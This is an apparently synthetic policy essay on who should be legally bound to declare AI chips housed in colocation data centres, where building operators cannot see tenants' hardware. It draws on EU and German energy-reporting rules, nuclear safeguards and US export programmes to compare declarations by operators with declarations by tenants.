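# Who can declare the AI hardware in colocation data centres, when operators cannot see what tenants install or run

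## What colocation is and why it leaves a declaration without an obvious author

In a colocation data centre, one company, the operator, supplies the space, electricity, cooling and security, and its customers, the tenants, bring in and run their own computers. Equinix and Digital Realty are among the big operators. Their tenants range from a firm with a few mail servers to a cloud company that fills a building with AI chips.

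A government that wants to regulate advanced AI, alone or by treaty, needs to know where the chips are, and the simplest way to find out is to make someone declare them. The declarant is the person or company legally bound to report what a site holds and answerable if the report is wrong. A company that keeps its own machines in its own building is the natural declarant for everything there. In a colocation data centre, one company operates the building while its tenants install and run their own machines, so the operator may never have known what hardware is inside.

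American electricity regulators also use the word "co-location", but for siting a large consumer of power, often a data centre, right beside a power plant. A data centre can be co-located in that sense even if a single company owns everything inside it.

### Retail, wholesale and the neighbouring cases

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data centre industry, describes the two main ways operators sell space as retail and wholesale. A retail tenant rents racks or a locked cage in a room it shares with others. A wholesale tenant takes a whole room, floor or building, usually on a long lease priced by power capacity. To find out about AI chips, a wholesale operator may have only one tenant to ask, while a retail operator may have hundreds, who come and go.

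The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs energy reporting by data centres, legally defines enterprise, colocation and co-hosting data centres. An enterprise data centre serves only the computing needs of the enterprise that operates it. In a colocation data centre, one or more customers install and manage their own networks, servers and storage. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides both the building and the servers on which customers run their services.

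Under these definitions, a building let whole to a single cloud company still counts as colocation, because only "one or more" customers are required. Amazon's own cloud data centres seem to fall under co-hosting, because outside customers run their software on Amazon's servers, but Pilz and Heim classify them as "enterprise". Percentages from different sources are therefore often based on different definitions. A single building can also fit more than one category. Pilz and Heim found that most colocation providers also offer pre-installed hardware, and under the EU rules, operators are to indicate when they sell both services.

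The Commission describes a colocation customer as a person or firm that "owns and manages" the equipment. This wording would cause trouble in an AI agreement, because plenty of AI hardware has a separate owner and manager.

### How much computing sits in someone else's building

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, using an industry survey from 2019, that colocation housed 30 to 50% of all hardware worldwide. That estimate is now out of date. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives shares of the world's data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for 48%. Other companies' on-premise data centres made up 32%, and colocation for customers other than hyperscalers made up 20%.

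But hyperscalers are tenants too. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* splits Synergy's 48% hyperscale share into 26 points that hyperscalers own and 22 that they lease. (Synergy itself says hyperscalers own almost 60% of their capacity, which would put the leased part nearer 20 points.) Together, hyperscalers' leases and ordinary colocation account for roughly two-fifths of the world's capacity, up from 32% in 2018. In all of these buildings, the company running the computers is not the owner. Hyperscalers' leases account for all of the growth, as ordinary colocation's share slipped from 22% to 20%.

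*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) puts colocation at more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. That fifth matches Synergy's 20%, so it probably excludes the capacity that hyperscalers lease, which would explain why it can look inconsistent with the other figures.

Hyperscalers differ widely in how much of their capacity they lease. DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) covers ten of them at the end of 2025. Colocation supplied about 12% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Google's, 30% of Amazon's and 40% of Microsoft's. It supplied all or nearly all of the capacity of Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and CoreWeave. Across the ten, about a third of live capacity was in colocation, compared with 44% of the capacity they had committed to or had under construction. The split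 was already close to even in North America, where the property firm JLL counted 19 GW of leased colocation and 20 GW of hyperscaler-owned capacity at the end of 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale*.

All of these counts cover computing in general, so the share of AI chips in leased space has to be roughly calculated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep a third of it in leased buildings, in line with DC Byte's average for all computing, their chips in leased space make up about 24% of the world's AI compute. The total in leased space could then range from 24% to 53%, depending on how much of the 29% owned by everyone else is also there. A reasonable guess is between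 a quarter and a half, though the hyperscalers may well house AI chips differently from their other machines.

Recent leasing is a reason to lean towards the upper end. AI has driven much of it since 2023, when Pilz and Heim's impression was that large AI clusters sat mostly in their owners' own data centres. In the third quarter of 2025, hyperscalers leased 7.4 GW in the United States, more than in all of 2024, according to figures from the investment bank TD Cowen reported in CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth*. Oracle took 5.4 GW of that, largely to serve OpenAI. In Europe, new colocation contracts for AI more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE's *European Data Centres Figures Q2 2026* (2026).

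These figures don't measure the size of the problem, though, because leased space is not always shared. If Oracle leases a whole building, everyone on the site knows whose machines are in it. The hard cases are smaller customers. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reports for JLL that individual enterprise customers typically want between 500 kW and 3 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated that 20 MW could host about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, or about 800 per megawatt. At that rate, one such customer could run between 400 and 2,400 H100s. That is tiny compared with the largest AI sites, but whether it is small enough to ignore depends on the threshold an agreement sets.

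### The parties who may each hold a piece

Pilz and Heim divide a data centre into three layers: the building, with its power, cooling and security; the hardware; and the computing service the hardware produces. One company can hold all three, as a bank does when it runs its own servers in its own building for its own use. In classic colocation, the operator holds the building and the tenant holds the hardware and the computing service. A cloud company can also put its hardware in a colocation building and rent out the computing, which adds its customers as a third party.

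Since 2023 the chains have grown longer, mostly because of GPU clouds (the trade press calls them neoclouds). A GPU cloud owns AI chips, often houses them in leased space, and rents out their use over a network. CoreWeave, the largest company that does only this, runs 49 data centres and leases essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Fluidstack, a smaller GPU cloud, operates five American sites and owns none of the buildings. Google, which neither owns nor runs these buildings, has guaranteed the lease payments at all five so that the landlords could borrow against those payments.

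GPU clouds often rent to other cloud companies. BNEF, an energy research firm, tracked contracts under which hyperscalers rent computing capacity from GPU clouds, worth perhaps more than $100 billion over the six months to March 2026. Steele describes hyperscalers both renting from GPU clouds and leasing to AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some of the compute it credits to an AI or technology company may belong partly to a data centre developer or to investors, often through a company set up for that one purpose, so it can be disputed who the owner is.

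Here is the full cast, with what each would ordinarily know. One company can fill several of these rows.

| Party | What it holds | What it ordinarily knows |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site, sometimes the shell of the building | Who the operator is |
| Colocation operator | Floor space, power, cooling, security | Who its tenants are and how much power each has reserved |
| Tenant | A contract for racks, a cage, a room or a building | Which machines it has brought in |
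| Sub-tenant | Part of a tenant's space | Its own machines; the operator may not know it exists |
| Chip-owning finance company | Legal title to chips that another firm runs | What it paid for, and where the other firm agreed to keep it |
| GPU cloud | Chips, and the service of renting them out | The number, model and location of its chips, and who rents them |
| End user | The use of chips for a time, over a network | Its own work, but usually not which building does it |

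Epoch AI has to simplify ownership in its public list of 99 large AI data centres, which have 15.7 GW of IT power between them, and names one owner for each of the biggest. It lists the Texas site called OpenAI Stargate Abilene under Oracle. The site carries OpenAI's name because OpenAI uses the computing, and since Oracle builds almost none of its own data centres, a third company supplies the building. Epoch counts a group of buildings as one data centre only if they have "a shared hardware owner or facility operator". That rule is sensible for research based on satellite images and permits, but a legal duty to declare must specify which of the two has to do it.

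### Not knowing the hardware, and not knowing the work

A colocation operator can have two gaps in its knowledge of a tenant. They are often described together as not seeing what the tenant is doing, but they have different remedies. The operator may not know whether a cage holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Or it may know that the cage holds AI chips, but not whether they are training a model, answering chatbot queries or sitting idle.

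Different parties lack different information. Many operators sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians do physical jobs on a tenant's equipment. An operator whose staff installed the servers knows what the hardware is, but not what it is used for. A GPU cloud provider knows its own chips well but may know little about what a customer runs on them. The end user knows what the work is, but Pilz and Heim point out that a cloud customer usually doesn't know where the hardware is.

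There is limited evidence that colocation operators don't know what hardware they house. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants, offers a likely explanation for why so many data centres failed to report under the EU's energy rules. It says that colocation operators may not have direct access to all the performance data of the servers they house, and that confidentiality clauses may stop them from passing on what they have. The consultants did not measure this, and because it is mostly about how machines perform, it is only weak evidence that operators don't know which machines they are.

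Colocation contracts don't settle whether the customer or the operator should declare the hardware. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* describes a standard arrangement in which the customer keeps control of its own equipment. Yet the two sides also negotiate power and uptime guarantees partly according to the servers the customer plans to use, so the operator learns something about the planned hardware before anyone signs. Shah and Feldman write that tenants' servers change constantly and that short-term local contractors often make the changes. The operator's information from the day of signing will therefore go out of date unless somebody updates it.

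Declaring chips requires knowledge only of the hardware, and an operator can count a tenant's servers without reading its data. So being unable to see any workloads is no reason to excuse an operator from declaring hardware. A tenant can still reasonably object that the size of its chip fleet is a trade secret, but that objection is about who gets to read the declaration.

### What a declaration has to get right

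In a verification regime, a declaration gives inspectors a list to compare with the hardware they find. Suppose they find 2,000 AI chips in a building. If the chips aren't on the list, the declarant has broken the rules, whatever the chips were doing, and whoever signed the declaration can be held responsible. Without a declaration, the inspectors would know only where the chips are, and would still have to work out whether anything was wrong.

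The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, checks a state's declaration for correctness and completeness. The declaration is correct if the declared nuclear material has not gone elsewhere, and complete if there is no undeclared material. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can use the declaration to see where to go and what to count, whereas checking completeness means showing that something does not exist.

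In a building with 40 tenants, 39 might accurately declare all their chips while the fortieth, which has 1,500, declares none. Every declaration an inspector checked would be correct, but the total for the building would be 1,500 chips short. The tenants who filed would have done nothing wrong, since none of them had a duty to vouch for the building as a whole.

Nuclear safeguards deal with this through a chain of responsibility. The IAEA's glossary defines a comprehensive safeguards agreement as one in which a state accepts safeguards on all the relevant material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or under its control. The state answers to the IAEA, and to do so it must run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA describes this system as the foundation for international inspection.

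The state, in turn, depends on the people who run the plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.23 Operating records* lists what a plant must record for each "material balance area", a zone for which the plant keeps a separate account of what comes in, what goes out and what remains. The records include data showing changes in the material's quantity and composition, the calibration of tanks and instruments, and estimated measurement errors. They also include the steps the plant took to make sure its physical inventory was "correct and complete". If material goes missing, the plant must document how it tried to find out how much and why.

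Nuclear declarations work because the plant operator handles the material. It fills the tanks and takes the samples, so it can account for the material using records from work it would have to do anyway. A colocation operator supplies electricity and cold water, which it can meter very well, but the tenant decides when servers arrive and leave. The operator may therefore have no inventory of them for a state to add up. A treaty that named it as "the facility operator" would copy the nuclear wording without the direct handling of declared items that made that wording work.

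Nuclear operators often don't own the material they handle either. A plant that enriches uranium or makes fuel routinely works on material that belongs to its customers. The IAEA's glossary gives a more unusual example in Euratom, the European nuclear community. Its founding treaty makes special fissile materials the property of the Community, while the Community's inspectors check them against the intended uses "as declared by the users". Safeguards can therefore work when the owner and the custodian are different parties, but the party that keeps the records has to be the one that handles the material. In a colocation building, the tenant usually handles the hardware. By this reasoning, the counterpart of the nuclear plant operator is the company renting the cage.

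In one respect, chips should be easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them individually instead of sampling a tank and estimating the error. The analogy with uranium suggests that the tenant should vouch for a declaration's correctness, but it doesn't help with completeness, because a tenant knows what is in its own cage and has no right to inspect the others. The operator is the only company on the site with a list of all the cages, and it may be unable to say what is in any of them. A state that signed an agreement would have to build its national declaration from these two partial accounts, and its law would have to specify who signs for each building.

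## The case for making the building operator declare

If the law has to name one signatory for each building, the operator is the obvious first candidate, partly because there are so few operators. According to the European Commission's 2025 assessment of data centres, more than 80 operators of all kinds, representing 90% of Europe's data centre capacity, have signed a voluntary climate pact. A regulator could get to know that many companies individually. Their far more numerous tenants would be much harder to track.

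Operators are also tied to their buildings. A tenant can move its servers out over a weekend, or go bankrupt and sell its chips abroad, but the building's planning permit and grid connection will still be in a company's name. If a declaration turns out to be false, the regulator knows where to send inspectors and whom to fine.

The operator also controls the doors that every server comes in through, and it meters and sells the electricity, which it can cut off. The European Commission's 2024 regulation defines a colocation operator as the company that manages and sells these services "in the entire colocation data centre". That makes it the natural company to vouch that a declaration is complete.

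The operator would not need to know already what its tenants have installed, because it could require them to report it, for example through a clause in the lease. The case for making the operator declare therefore depends heavily on whether tenants would comply, and evidence on this has been coming from the EU since 2024.

### What EU operators have to report

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires "owners and operators" of data centres to disclose information about the centres' energy use, but the 2024 regulation that set up the reporting scheme puts the duty on operators alone. Anyone who operates a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report to a European database, separately for each site. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May.

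The operators' trade association, EUDCA, explains the rules in its online guide *Energy Efficiency Directive*, which counts 31 items to report. Most describe the building, such as its floor area, its energy and water use, and the waste heat it passes on. Two describe the machines: the total capacity of the servers and that of the storage equipment. Both totals include tenants' equipment, so the scheme tests in practice whether an operator can report on other companies' hardware.

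The Commission seems to have expected colocation operators to struggle with these two figures, because it allowed them several alternatives to full reporting. In the first two rounds, an operator that couldn't gather enough data could report on part of the building, with an estimate of how much of the computer room floor its figures covered.

Another concession, which has no end date, lets an operator collect data on only 90% of its new servers, measured by their power demand, and extrapolate to the rest. If tenants have installed 10 MW of new servers and the operator has figures for 9 MW, it can divide the total capacity of those 9 MW by 0.9 and report the result for all 10 MW. This is sensible for energy statistics, because the missing tenants probably resemble the others. In a chip declaration, however, the missing megawatt could hold about 800 H100s, by Pilz and Heim's figures, and a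 tenant with that many chips may have withheld its data because of them.

The regulation also lets operators survey their customers anonymously. EUDCA points out that operators don't have to run this survey and that EU law doesn't require customers to answer it. The operator is therefore legally responsible for figures that its customers don't have to provide. Anonymity would also be a problem for declaring chips, because inspectors couldn't check an answer without knowing which cage it came from.

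Reporting on servers also started late. The duty covers only equipment installed after the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024, and the first reports, due that September, were about 2023. Nobody had to report servers in that round, so the two-round grace period covered only one round of server data.

### Who reported

The Commission's consultants found that 770 data centres reported in the first round, or 35% of an estimated 2,199 in the EU. Their assessment has no usable data from six member states. It breaks the figures down by type of data centre only for Germany, as follows.

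| Type of German data centre | Sites listed in a commercial directory | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 158 | 95 | 60% |
| Colocation | 203 | 99 | 49% |
| Co-hosting | 168 | 36 | 21% |
| Type not given | – | 105 | – |
| Total | 529 | 335 | 63% |

The share of Germany's colocation sites that reported could be anywhere from 49% to almost 100%. The low figure counts only the reports classified as colocation, and it is lower than the share for enterprise sites but far higher than the share for co-hosting sites. These three types account for only 230 of the 335 reports. The consultants don't explain the other 105, though they mention elsewhere that operators could tick more than one type. If all 105 were colocation sites, nearly every colocation site in the directory would have reported.

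The number of sites that should have reported is equally unreliable. The same assessment elsewhere puts the German total at 456 instead of 529, which raises the national rate from 63% to 73%. For most countries, the consultants started from Data Center Map, a directory in which listing is voluntary. They also couldn't separate sites below 500 kW, most of which had no duty to report. The 35% is therefore a poor measure of how many operators broke the rules. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that did report across the EU, so colocation operators did not avoid reporting as a group.

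The first round is also weak evidence about tenants, because it included no server figures. Operators mostly had to report things they could read off their own meters and floor plans, and many sites still sent nothing. Governments were partly to blame. Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and advises their operators, found in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025) that 21 countries had not yet passed the national laws needed for reporting. Three had not appointed the official who had to start the process, so operators there had no way to report.

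Operators who did take part could usually describe their buildings. About 99% of the reports gave a valid figure for computer room floor area, and 96% gave one for the energy used by IT equipment, though "valid" means little more than that the field had been filled in. When the consultants checked whether the numbers were plausible, they judged only 77% of the sites reliable. Some sites had reported running at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

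The consultants' findings also weaken one argument for choosing operators, that regulators already know who they are. No country could give the consultants a full count of its data centres, and the EU has no comprehensive register of operators. The local planning office presumably knows about each building, but the ministry that has to chase up missing reports may not. A government could list buildings more easily than tenants, because large buildings with large grid connections are hard to hide. It would need that list before the first declarations were due, so that it could tell which ones were missing.

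### Tenants who refused

Tenants were already resisting before server figures first fell due in May 2025. In February 2025, Dietrich reported that several large hyperscalers had refused to give their data to either the EU database or their colocation operators. They were also telling operators not to report on any building where a hyperscaler was the only tenant. One operator said that several hyperscalers and enterprise customers had rejected contract clauses that would have required them to supply the data.

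A briefing from the Uptime Institute gives a milder account. It says at least two hyperscale tenants had told operators to treat all data from their sole-tenant buildings as confidential, which is different from not reporting it. The briefing names Dietrich as its contact, so the two accounts probably draw on the same conversations. Uptime also works for operators, who would gain if the duty moved to someone else. Some large tenants probably did refuse, but nobody has published how many or how much capacity they rent.

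The dispute was sharpest over buildings with one tenant, even though these should be the easiest to declare. In such a building, any total is also the tenant's own figure, so an anonymous survey cannot disguise it. The operator's problem there was getting permission. This is a large exception because hyperscalers lease so much capacity.

The tenants had a reason to worry about confidentiality. The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures secret and publish only totals, but the Netherlands passed a law requiring publication and posted all of its 2024 reporting forms. EUDCA traces the problem to a contradiction in EU law. The directive requires certain facts about individual sites to be made public, while the regulation written under it requires individual reports to stay confidential.

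Dietrich also blames a "mistaken belief" among some tenants that compliance is the operator's job alone. That belief looks correct under EU law, since the regulation gives tenants no duty. But Dietrich is right in practice, because an operator can't supply server figures that its tenants don't share.

These refusals also show that an operator's ability to cut off power may give it little leverage in practice. An operator could threaten to disconnect a small retail customer over missing paperwork, but it would probably not threaten a hyperscaler that rents the whole building and might rent the next one.

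Equinix, which has many smaller customers, was in a stronger position. It issued guidance and a mandate requiring its tenants to provide the server and storage figures, but Dietrich found that it had defined both wrongly. The EU measures server capacity as the work a server can do per second, while Equinix asked for the work per second per watt. That is a measure of efficiency, and efficiencies can't be added up to give a total, because a thousand identical servers are exactly as efficient as one. For storage, the EU rules count the drives in dedicated storage equipment, while Equinix asked for the drives inside servers.

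Dietrich doesn't report how many tenants complied, so we can't tell from the mandate whether a large operator can get answers. The mandate does show a risk of collecting declarations through operators. A tenant that misreads a form gets only its own answer wrong, but if an operator misreads the rules and passes its mistake on to every customer, all the answers from all its buildings could be wrong in the same way. The operator would also have trouble noticing the mistake, since colocation operators have no means of checking the server figures that tenants give them, according to Uptime's briefing.

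Another operator told Dietrich it was thinking of sending its tenants a general letter asking for their data, in the hope that nobody would reply. Dietrich took this as frustration, but it was also a rational response to the rules. Every reply would have meant more work on figures the operator couldn't check, and if nobody replied, it could say that it had asked.

Uptime concludes in its briefing that collecting this data through colocation operators has proved "unworkable", and it wants the companies that run the IT equipment to report directly. But the briefing also contains some evidence that this change would not fix all the reporting problems. Microsoft and Google submitted incomplete or incorrectly completed forms for data centres that they own and operate in the Netherlands. No colocation operator was involved at those sites, so some of the bad reporting must have had other causes.

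### What full compliance would still miss

Even if every tenant had answered every question correctly, the EU would not know where its AI chips are, because its measure of server capacity comes from tests of the central processor (CPU), the general-purpose chip that every server has. The measure is a score from a standard benchmark, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT). Operators can even look up the score in a table of CPU part numbers.

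Most AI computing happens on accelerators, which are chips separate from the CPU. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100. If two servers have identical CPUs but one also has eight H100s, that server is worth many times as much and can train AI models, but a lookup by CPU part number gives both the same score. The Commission's consultants accept that the measure may have been too vague to capture the performance of GPU servers.

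Uptime suggested measuring GPU servers separately, in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), and warned against adding the result to the CPU scores. This measure would be much closer to what an AI agreement needs. But a total in teraflops doesn't show the number of chips or their models, and inspectors would need to know both.

The rules on timing and size leave gaps too. Operators report the servers in place on 31 December, so a cluster installed in early January and removed just before the next 31 December would never appear, although it could have trained models for almost a year. Operators also don't have to report H100s installed in 2023, because the duty covers only equipment installed since June 2024. A site just under the 500 kW threshold could hold about 400 H100s, and it doesn't have to report at all unless national law sets a lower limit.

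A defender of operator declarations can fairly reply that a better form would fix these faults. A chip declaration could require only the number of each listed model a tenant has. This is far easier to provide than what the EU asked for, since a tenant can get it from its purchase records without running or looking up a benchmark. Equinix would probably not have got it wrong. In this respect, the EU scheme makes operator declarations look harder than they need to be. But tenants who wouldn't disclose a CPU score are likely to be even more protective of the number of AI chips they own.

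### The 2026 revision

The Commission has since revised the rules, mainly to create a public label that rates each data centre's energy and water efficiency from A to G. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, delete the four items on data traffic and keep those on server and storage capacity. The accompanying draft of the main text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), explains that the label won't use the traffic figures and that reporting them was causing difficulties for parts of the industry.

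Colocation operators had similar difficulties with server capacity, and the draft keeps that requirement but loosens it. It removes the two-round limit on operators' permission to report on only part of a building. Surveying customers stays optional, and tenants still have no duty to answer. After two rounds of reports, the Commission chose to accept the gap in operators' knowledge.

The Commission published a second version in July. The law firm Linklaters lists the main changes in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), and none of them concerns server capacity, so the requirement has probably survived. The Commission adopted the regulation on 21 September 2026, according to *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), a statement from a technology trade association. It published the final text, *Commission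 Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026), the same day.

After the Commission adopted the text, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the drafts, the regulation takes effect 20 days after its official publication. The 2024 rules were therefore probably still in force at the start of December 2026, even if neither body objected.

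The label could give operators a commercial reason to report. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and Linklaters expects banks and public buyers to take them into account. But the rating depends on energy and water use, which operators can largely measure themselves, so the label gives them little reason to press tenants about their servers.

Stronger rules on hardware may come later. Linklaters notes that the Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028, and that the review will consider new indicators for IT equipment and partial audits of the reported data. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Once a poor figure can put a site in breach of a legal standard, operators and tenants will have more reason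 to misreport their figures, and audits will matter more.

### An American attempt to ask about customers

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department announced the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let data centres abroad apply for approval to receive controlled AI chips without a separate export licence for each shipment. In return, applicants had to give the department information about their customers. A European operator gains little by pressing its tenants for server figures, but a data centre that wanted American chips had a strong reason to get this information from its customers, or to turn away those who wouldn't provide it.

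However, the programme fits colocation imperfectly, because the applicant was the company that wanted to receive the chips, and in a colocation building that is normally the tenant. Asking a cloud company who uses its chips also differs from asking a landlord what is in a locked cage, because the landlord cannot see what the tenant has installed.

The programme had little time to produce results, and there seem to be no published ones to compare with the European results. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule replaced it with two new kinds of approval, one "universal" and one "national". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it in the meantime, which left the status of the original programme unclear.

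### What defenders of the idea could change

The most obvious fix is to require tenants to give operators the information they need, which EU law does not do. EUDCA notes that member states can already add this duty in national law, and that operators can try to add it by contract. An AI agreement could require every tenant to tell the operator which declarable chips it has, and could override any contract clause that stops the operator from passing the answer on. This would remove one of the reasons Uptime reports tenants give for refusing, that they have no legal obligation.

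Under this arrangement, each tenant would be answerable for the number of chips in its cage. The operator would vouch only that its list of tenants was complete, that it had asked all of them, and that it had named any who didn't reply. In the building with 40 tenants, the one with 1,500 undeclared chips would have to either lie in writing or appear on the operator's list as having refused to answer. A regulator can act on a refusal straight away, but catching a lie would depend on what the operator can measure for itself.

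This means the chip counts come largely from the tenant, and the operator does little more than pass them on. But the operator's list of tenants is the only document that shows whether any declarations are missing, so it would still be worth a separate legal duty.

Confidentiality should be easier to fix, because the EU's problem was partly one of drafting. Its directive and its regulation contradicted each other, and one country published data that another part of the law was meant to keep secret. An AI agreement could set the confidentiality rules in a single text that binds every participating government. It could also have each tenant send its chip count straight to the regulator and give the operator only a receipt, so that the operator could confirm every tenant had filed without learning what any of them owned. This might satisfy a GPU cloud that doesn't want the operator to know its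 business. It would do less for the hyperscalers in Dietrich's account, which wouldn't give their data to the EU database either.

Penalties are the remaining tool, and EU law left them to the member states. Dietrich counted six countries with national reporting laws in early 2025, of which two, Germany and the Netherlands, could punish operators for not complying. The Commission estimates that 73% of German sites and 44% of Dutch sites reported, compared with 23% in the other 25 countries combined. Penalties probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much, because France reached 50% and Poland 41% without being on Dietrich's list of countries with penalties, and a German law that makes smaller sites report inflates Germany's rate.

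Penalties would also have to fall on the right company. If a tenant refuses to answer and the government fines the operator, the operator's easiest way to avoid the fine may be to write down a plausible number, which is worse for an inspector than a blank. A better rule would fine operators for leaving a tenant off the list, and tenants for refusing or lying. As a last resort, the government could order the operator to cut a tenant's power. Few operators would choose to disconnect their biggest customer without such an order, and it would protect them if the tenant sued.

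## The case for making the equipment's owner declare

Even in the improved version of operator reporting, tenants supply every chip count. A simpler law would require each tenant to sign its own count and send it directly to the regulator.

The tenant chose and paid for the machines and decided where to put them. It already keeps invoices that give the model and quantity, serial numbers for warranty claims, and an asset register for its accountants and insurers. It can use these records to work out how many H100s it has in a building.

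Whoever knows what hardware is installed should be liable for the declaration. A regulator can reasonably fine a tenant that signs a false count, because the tenant either lied or failed to count its own machines. If the landlord signs instead, a court first has to establish whether the landlord lied, was careless or believed a lying tenant. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The company running the chips is almost always the one that could most cheaply avoid a wrong count.

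Direct reporting keeps landlords out of their tenants' business and also suits companies with chips in many places. A cloud company with chips in twelve leased buildings and three of its own could file one return for all fifteen, instead of answering twelve landlords' questionnaires and filing separately for the three it owns.

Tenants far outnumber operators, but this is less of a problem for AI chips than for servers in general, because five hyperscalers own most of the chips. A regulator could probably cover most of the remaining chips by adding the larger GPU clouds and AI developers, although the small owners it missed would be the hardest to find.

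### Uptime's proposal

The Uptime Institute has the most developed version of this idea, though designed for energy reporting. In February 2025, Dietrich proposed that whoever operates the IT equipment should report its capacity directly to the national or EU database. Each company would report under a "unique, anonymous identifier" and give separate figures for each data centre, which would also have an anonymous identifier. Governments would have to keep the data confidential. Companies below a minimum size would be exempt, and Dietrich suggested a threshold between 100 and 250 kW of installed IT equipment.

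At Pilz and Heim's rate of about 800 H100s per megawatt, 100 kW would power about 80 H100s and 250 kW about 200. Either threshold would cover the enterprise customers JLL describes, who typically want at least 500 kW.

Such reports would be useful for AI chips because they break the figures down by site. Inspectors could go and count the chips if a company declared 1,200 in one building and 1,800 in another, but not if it declared only a total of 3,000 for Europe.

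Inspectors need to know where a figure came from, however, so the anonymity would have to change, as it would in the EU's anonymous surveys. The regulator would hold the key that links each identifier to a company and an address, and the data would stay anonymous to everyone else. Dietrich doesn't specify who would hold the key. This version would not help companies that object to the government knowing their totals.

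### What Germany asks of tenants

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 looks like a trial of tenant reporting, because it regulates tenants as a legal category alongside data centre operators. The Act's term for them is "operators of information technology", meaning those who run machines inside a data centre that somebody else operates. The heading of section 13, on the duty to provide information, names both groups (gesetze.legal, *Inhaltsübersicht EnEfG*).

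The act requires much less of tenants than this heading suggests. *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (Böhm, Buda and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the German digital industry association Bitkom, lists only one requirement for IT operators, which is to set up an energy or environmental management system under section 12. The data centre operator is responsible for the yearly report under section 13.

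| | Data centre operator | IT operator (the tenant) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered from | 300 kW of connected load | 50 kW of connected load |
| Management system | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2025 |
| Outside certification of that system, for private companies | From 1 MW, since January 2026 | Above 500 kW, since January 2026 |
| Yearly report to the government | Yes, by 31 March | No |

The operator's report covers the previous calendar year. It must contain every item in an annex to the act and in the EU's 2024 regulation, and the operator must publish the annex information as well as submit it. Section 14 sets up the national register that receives the reports. Section 15 requires data centres to tell each customer how much energy it has used. A chip declaration needs information to go the other way, from tenant to operator.

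Germany therefore shows only that a legislature can put duties directly on quite small tenants, not whether tenants will declare their hardware. Fifty kilowatts is enough for about 40 H100s, or five standard servers with eight chips each.

The two thresholds also measure different things. Böhm and colleagues say the 300 kW includes cooling and lighting, so a site with 200 kW of IT and 150 kW of other systems is covered. They think the tenant's 50 kW can only mean the IT equipment. They also describe a disagreement over how to measure a building's load. Bitkom would count only the equipment installed, while the economy ministry and the agency enforcing the act count the maximum power in the operator's grid contract, whether or not the site uses it. The government's approach is better for catching evasion, because a half-empty site can't fall below the threshold just by leaving machines switched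 off.

### The 2026 amendment

In April 2026 the economy ministry circulated a draft amendment that would come closer to tenant reporting by requiring IT operators to cooperate in the reporting under section 13. The landlords' response, the German Datacenter Association's *Position zum Entwurf eines „Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie“* (2026), calls this duty plausible but too weak because it gives tenants little incentive to cooperate. The association argues that the companies running the IT systems should collect the IT figures themselves, if anyone needs them at all.

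It also asked for protection for operators whose tenants are late. The draft would give an operator four weeks to produce its evidence in a spot check. If a tenant has demonstrably caused the delay, the association wants the government to pause the deadline or extend it to six months, suspend penalties, and accept a standard estimate in the meantime. That is fair to the operator, but in a chip declaration six months is long enough for a tenant to move its machines elsewhere. The operator should get the extra time only after naming the tenant, so that the regulator can pursue the tenant immediately.

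Bitkom, whose members include most of the big global technology companies, was more concerned with limiting what tenants hand over. In *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), its comments on the draft, Bitkom accepts that IT operators may have to supply data, but only data that they alone control and that the landlord can't get another way. It also wants the data aggregated and anonymised enough that nobody could identify an individual customer or system, even indirectly. This might work for energy policy, but it would make a chip declaration useless, because inspectors need to find individual systems. Both associations also want to scrap the national register and report only to the EU's.

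The internet industry association eco objected to including IT operators in general because EU law doesn't include them. It is right about EU law, but its argument is about harmonisation and doesn't address who knows what is in the racks.

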